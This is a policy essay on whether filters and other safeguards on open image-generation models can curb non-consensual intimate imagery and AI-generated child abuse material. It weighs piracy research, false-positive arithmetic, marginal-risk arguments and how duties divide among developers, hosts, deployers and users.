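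Kamachee and colleagues think this kind of friction matters especially because many perpetrators are teenagers. They add that filters spare users explicit pictures they didn't ask for and keep abusive apps from seeming normal. Filters can also make the law easier to enforce, since someone who deliberately disabled one can hardly claim to have made a nude image by accident.

The objection that users can remove filters is weak against a rule for deployers. Lensa's customers could not have removed a filter that ran on Prisma's servers. They could have switched to an app without one, so the rule would work better if it covered most of the market.

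### What online piracy suggests about friction

Kamachee and colleagues point to online piracy as evidence that friction works. They write that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. Their source, a 2023 Hudson Institute memo by the economist Michael Smith, reports the narrower finding that e-book sales rose by "more than 14 percent" after search engines removed some of the links to pirated copies. The memo doesn't contain the 11% figure.

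Other piracy research supports this idea. For *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy*, researchers built a search engine and changed the order of its results. With ordinary results, 80% of participants chose to buy a film legally, according to TorrentFreak's *Search Engines Can Diminish Online Piracy, Research Finds* (2014). The share rose to 94% when most of the top results were legal and fell to 57% when most were pirated. Participants could find both legal and pirated results in every version.

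Blocking pirate sites increased legal viewing only when many sites were blocked at once. When British internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users moved to other pirate sites or got around the block, and their legal viewing hardly changed, according to Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy* (2015). After providers blocked 19 sites at once, former users of those sites increased their use of paid streaming by 12%, with increases of 3.5% among the lightest users and 23.6% among the heaviest, according to Smith's *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*. Making piracy harder therefore changed the behaviour of committed pirates too, although they also had the most pirated viewing to replace.

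One host may achieve little by removing image models on its own. When Civitai banned models of real people, users moved thousands of those models to Hugging Face. If the large hosts removed the same files at the same time, the files would be much harder to replace.

The percentages from the piracy studies don't apply to image generators. Pirates have to find a source for every new film, whereas someone who has downloaded a model never needs the host again. The studies also measured how many people switched to a legal product, and a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. People who want one may therefore persist longer than film pirates, or they may lose interest. Because the studies covered links and websites, their results support removing nudification tools from search engines and hosts more directly than they support output filters.

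### Models that are already public

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its many retrained versions will remain in circulation whatever developers do next. Kamachee and colleagues use the term "cat-out-of-the-bag" for the argument that protecting a new model therefore seems pointless, because people can use an old one if the new one refuses to draw nudes. Kapoor and colleagues accept the argument's premise, since they expect people to keep misusing released models even if future ones have robust safeguards.

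Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, made a similar argument before any of this happened. In a 2022 Taipei Times column by Parmy Olson, he defended releasing Stable Diffusion by saying that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway". He expected people to adjust by assuming that any surprising picture was fake. Olson was uneasy about the release but agreed that somebody else would have published such a model.

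They were probably right about that, but a delay of even a year would have given schools, police and legislators time to prepare. Mostaque's prediction about public disbelief fits political hoaxes better than non-consensual intimate imagery, because a girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her can be humiliated even if they all know it is fake.

Safeguards on new models can still make a difference, because old models are less useful to abusers. An image model from 2022 can't by itself produce a convincing video. An analyst quoted by the IWF says that offenders on dark-web forums praise every new development in generative AI for making abuse material more realistic, more severe or more immersive. The number of new models of real people on Civitai also jumped in the month that Flux appeared.

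Hobbyists refused to move to Stable Diffusion 2.0 and kept using version 1.5, which weakens the argument that people will adopt newer models even if they have safeguards. Flux drew people away from older models because its pictures were clearly better, an advantage 2.0 lacked. The leading developers therefore have the least excuse for leaving safeguards out, since their models are the most likely to attract users anyway.

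Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices by large companies set norms for everyone else. Their example is LAION-5B, released in March 2022. Developers trained models on it for more than two years before LAION released a cleaned version, and people still use those models. This is good evidence that early mistakes last, but it also supports the other side, because a later correction does little about copies already in use. A better reason to reject the argument that filters are pointless once unprotected models are public is that every developer can use it. If each one points to the others' unprotected models, none of them will improve.

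### Lawful pictures that filters block

Many explicit pictures harm nobody. Painters, sex educators and doctors use nudity in their work, as do adults who make pornography with consenting performers. A filter that detects nudity blocks all of these pictures, and it can mistakenly block holiday photographs too.

The adult industry has reason to worry about broad rules. The Free Speech Coalition, its US trade association, described a 2025 bill in North Carolina as "A porn ban disguised as an anti-NCII bill". In *The 2026 Legislative Outlook* (2026), it objected to an Arizona bill that would require "complicated, contradictory documentation" of consent. Gibson and colleagues had suggested that image services borrow the pornography industry's methods of verifying consent, but the industry itself finds some versions of this paperwork unworkable.

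The association also warns, in *FSC and Coalition Partners Call on Arizona Governor to Veto AV Law*, that people have used the label "harmful to minors" to censor art, sex education and health resources. Kauer similarly calls the wording of the TAKE IT DOWN Act dangerously vague. These objections concern age checks, paperwork and removal requests, not filters on image generators. They apply to filters only to the extent that lawmakers or companies define forbidden pictures just as loosely.

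How many harmless pictures a filter blocks depends on how common explicit pictures are, as well as on how accurate the filter is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service generates a million images, of which 2% are explicit. Its filter catches 90% of the explicit images and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It then blocks 18,000 of the 20,000 explicit images and 49,000 of the 980,000 harmless ones. Of the 67,000 blocked images, 73% are harmless. In general, the harmless share of blocked images is

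$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+dp}$$

where $p$ is the share of all images that are explicit, $d$ is the share of explicit images that the filter catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless images that it wrongly blocks. Keeping $d$ at 90% and changing the other two gives very different results:

| Explicit share of images | Harmless images wrongly blocked | Total blocked per million | Harmless share of those blocked |
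|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 67,000 | 73% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 22,900 | 21% |
| 73% | 5% | 670,500 | 2% |

The last row uses the share of sexual requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded when they set up their own image editors on Hugging Face. A filter that would annoy users of a general drawing app could be suitable for a little-known image editor, where only a small share of its blocks would be mistakes. One rule for every service would therefore work badly. A law could instead set a maximum error rate for each type of service, or require filters only on tools that edit photographs of people.

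Not all of the 18,000 correctly blocked images in the first example are abusive. If one in ten showed a real person who hadn't consented, only 1,800 of the 67,000 blocked images, or less than 3%, would be NCII. Supporters of filters argue that blocking a harmless image does much less harm than missing an abusive one. Someone whose beach scene disappears can usually try again, while a victim can't undo a fake nude that has spread through a school. This argument is weaker if the filter repeatedly blocks the same artist or a health charity's whole campaign.

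Filters also make more mistakes with some subjects than others. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, for example, blocked harmless pictures of Donald Trump but not of Joe Biden. Until recently, deployers could learn little about the errors made by classifiers that detect new CSAM, one of the most sensitive types of filter. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) says that platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of these classifiers, which were opaque and whose makers were reluctant to publish evidence of how well they worked.

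OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier in November 2026. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers the classifier's performance for different demographic groups and its precision in real use, which is the share of flagged images that it was right to flag. Precision is only 27% in the first row of the model card's table. A law requiring deployers of ordinary nudity filters to publish the same measurements would help users judge whether a filter was too strict.

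A narrower filter would address part of the objection by blocking a picture only if it is sexual and still shows the face from an uploaded photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul's prototype uses the same criterion to test Hugging Face Spaces. Such a filter would allow medical drawings and nudes of invented people, but it would still block a woman who wanted a nude of herself unless the service could verify that she was the person in the photograph. Kamachee and colleagues accept that sexual image generators could have ethical uses between consenting adults, but say this would require training data collected with consent and a serious effort to prevent abuse.

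### Judging only the added risk

Open weights also have benefits that supporters of filters have to consider. Kapoor and colleagues list five: open models let more people decide what a model may do, make it easier to build new products, support science, let outsiders inspect them, and reduce the power of a few companies. Mostaque made the first point more bluntly when he told Olson that control should not lie with "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto".

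Access to model weights has helped research in this field, because researchers needed the weights to retrain models and test how long erased content stays erased. Filters can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a team that needed a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour online, including toxic comments.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concludes that critics should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools or closed models. It proposes six steps for assessing this risk. It also reviews seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six.

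Existing tools for making NCII were already harmful. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes open-source face-swapping models that have been available since 2017 and support nearly 200 programs for making fake nudes. People without technical skills can use these programs within minutes, though the results often look fake. The table shows how Kapoor and colleagues applied their test in 2024 and what later evidence adds.

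| Step | Answer in 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and groups make images of people they know and of public figures | Only 3.6% of the requests to Bouchaud and Semenzin's editors involved a recognisable person |
| Risk without open models | Photoshop and face swaps; users of one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women | Nearly 200 programs built on older open tools, according to Ding and Suresh |
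| Existing defences | Social media companies can remove images, and the non-profit StopNCII coordinates removals | US platforms have had to act within 48 hours since May 2026 |
| Evidence of added risk | Non-experts can use models fine-tuned to depict a specific person; several documented cases of harm | Civitai had 34,439 "Celebrity" models by the end of 2024 |
| Ease of defence | Stopping the spread of general models is not feasible, but removing specialised ones is | Civitai banned models of real people, and more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face |
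| Uncertainty | People will keep misusing released models, even if later ones are safer | Some safeguards in the weights survive limited retraining |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" developed a test of how much risk open models add beyond existing technology. It concluded that they posed "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but that the added risk for finding software vulnerabilities was low. The argument that critics should count only added risk is therefore a poor defence of image generators without safety filters.

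A defender of open models could reply that this baseline makes closed models look safer than they are. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* cites an estimate that users of Grok, a closed system, made three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 of children. That averages more than 11,000 images an hour, which is higher than either hourly peak that other researchers cite for the same episode, so the estimates must have counted different things. Whichever is right, an open model adds little risk compared with a closed one that undresses people in images on request, but a great deal compared with one that refuses, such as ChatGPT or Gemini.

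The test can also be too lenient if people apply it to one release at a time. If each new model makes abuse only 10% easier than the last, every developer can say its own contribution is small, but after five releases abuse is 61% easier (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

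It also misses some changes in the kind of harm. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Portnoff, 2025), a set of conference slides, states that 11% of recent sexual extortion reports to NCMEC in which the tactics were apparent involved threatening children with fake sexual images. Such extortion used to depend mostly on getting a real picture from the child.

The two camps are closer than they appear. Stella Biderman of the open-source research group EleutherAI co-wrote both Kapoor's paper and Kamachee's. Kamachee's paper, the later of the two, calls open models important for research and for spreading power, and recommends safeguards rather than a ban. A model trained without explicit images would keep most of the benefits of openness. It would mainly disadvantage people who want to generate such images. They could retrain the model to do so, but abusers could too.

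### Stability AI's changing position

In August 2022, Stability AI told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility" under the licence. Mostaque expected 99% of users to have good intentions, according to Olson's Taipei Times column. Stability AI (2024) told Australia's online safety regulator that developers had downloaded its models more than 100 million times by early 2024. If Mostaque's estimate also held for downloads, more than a million were by people without good intentions.

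The company took on some responsibility itself within three months by filtering explicit images out of the training data for version 2.0. Fortune (2022) reported that Mostaque told users the company had to prevent pictures of either children or pornography, because a model that could make both was dangerous. Some users accused the company of censorship.

Stability AI's written rules are now much stricter. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans NCII by name, along with any content relating to sexual acts, and forbids bypassing the company's safeguards. The policy also covers people who run the weights on their own computers, so an adult who uses a current model at home to draw fictional sexual scenes breaks the rules. The company says it may suspend violators' access to its products if it learns about them, but it is unlikely to learn about people who work alone at home.

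Stability AI's transparency report for the year to April 2025 describes more substantial precautions. The company filtered explicit images out of its training data, checked prompts, uploads and results on its own service, and tested every model before release. For these tests, it used prompts for adult nudity and sex as a stand-in for CSAM. A British police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release and could not generate CSAM with it. The report doesn't mention tests after retraining.

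During that year the company sent 13 reports to NCMEC and received no reports of CSAM from users. These numbers cover only the services it can monitor. The company also attaches a digital label to pictures from its own service to identify the model that made them, but it had not built this labeling into its open models.

Stability AI says on a separate page, *Stable Safety*, that it filters training data "in versions of Stable Diffusion developed exclusively by Stability AI". This wording leaves out the original model, which was a joint release.

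### Developers, hosts, deployers and users

A duty makes sense only for someone who can both notice a problem and do something about it. The four parties differ a great deal in this respect:

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data and its own test results | Explicit training images, unsafe releases; nothing on copies already downloaded |
| Host | Uploaded files, descriptions, accounts and download counts | Further downloads, repeat uploaders, and apps running on its site |
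| Deployer | Prompts, uploaded photographs, finished pictures and often payments | Individual pictures and customers, but only on its own service |
| User | Everything, including whether the person in the picture agreed | Their own abuse |

It makes sense to hold users responsible, because only they and the person in the picture know whether there was consent. But the users who cause harm are the ones who ignore that responsibility, so there is reason to hold others responsible too. Deployers are in the best position to run filters, because they see each request and can suspend the customer who made it.

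Campaigners have pressed both the companies that make image generators and those that host related software. In 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, objected that GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, was hosting software for making sexual deepfakes. In 2025 RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, warned that Grok's "spicy" video setting would lead to abuse, in a statement Kamachee and colleagues cite. After people used Grok's image editor to undress women in pictures on X, 35 attorneys general urged xAI to add safeguards immediately, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

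Casper, Christoffersen and Yew went further in an early essay, blaming both OpenAI and Stability AI. They argued that OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2 had prompted others to develop similar models, and that both companies' attempts to prevent misuse had foreseeably failed. The charge against Stability AI is much stronger. OpenAI said it could foresee imitators, but requiring a company to prevent others from copying its ideas would discourage anybody from publishing research.

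Child-protection groups generally want everyone involved in developing and providing image generators to have safety duties. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint safety protocol for developers, hosts and others, covering model design, monitoring, access controls and responses to misuse. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the institute acknowledges that checks on a model before release "cannot fully prevent misuse", particularly when people can run it at home. The protocol is voluntary, and Thorn's *Safety by Design* says that changes at individual companies aren't enough without shared rules. Thorn also wants reports of abuse images to include the prompt and the model where a company knows them, which would help fill one of the largest gaps in the hotline data.

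The IWF wants the British government to require developers to test their systems before release and ensure that the systems "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". No capable open-weight image model could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because nobody has shown a safeguard that withstands unlimited retraining. To write a workable law, lawmakers would have to specify how much effort a model must resist, such as a certain number of training steps, and accept that some people will put in more.

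Public opinion supports the charity's position. In a survey of 2,204 British adults that the IWF published in March 2026, 82% wanted regulation to make AI systems safe by design and 78% wanted companies to test for harms before release. Few people would say they prefer an unsafe product, so the survey is better evidence of concern than of support for any particular filter. It doesn't show how many would still agree if the rule meant losing open models or having harmless pictures blocked.

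Compulsory safeguards would also burden some developers more than others. Kamachee and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages. The developer would first let people prompt the model, then let them fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and publish the weights only after studying how people misused it. They concede that this would be harder for academics and small companies, which may not be able to afford months of running a public service. A large host that already has the computers and users could run the early stages for them.

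Kapoor and colleagues found no established norms for dividing responsibility between the developer of an open model and the people who use it. They recommend that developers list which precautions they have taken and which they leave to deployers, and that deployers check this list before choosing a model. If Stability AI had published such a list in 2022, Prisma would have found it harder to blame the training data for the nude images Lensa produced.
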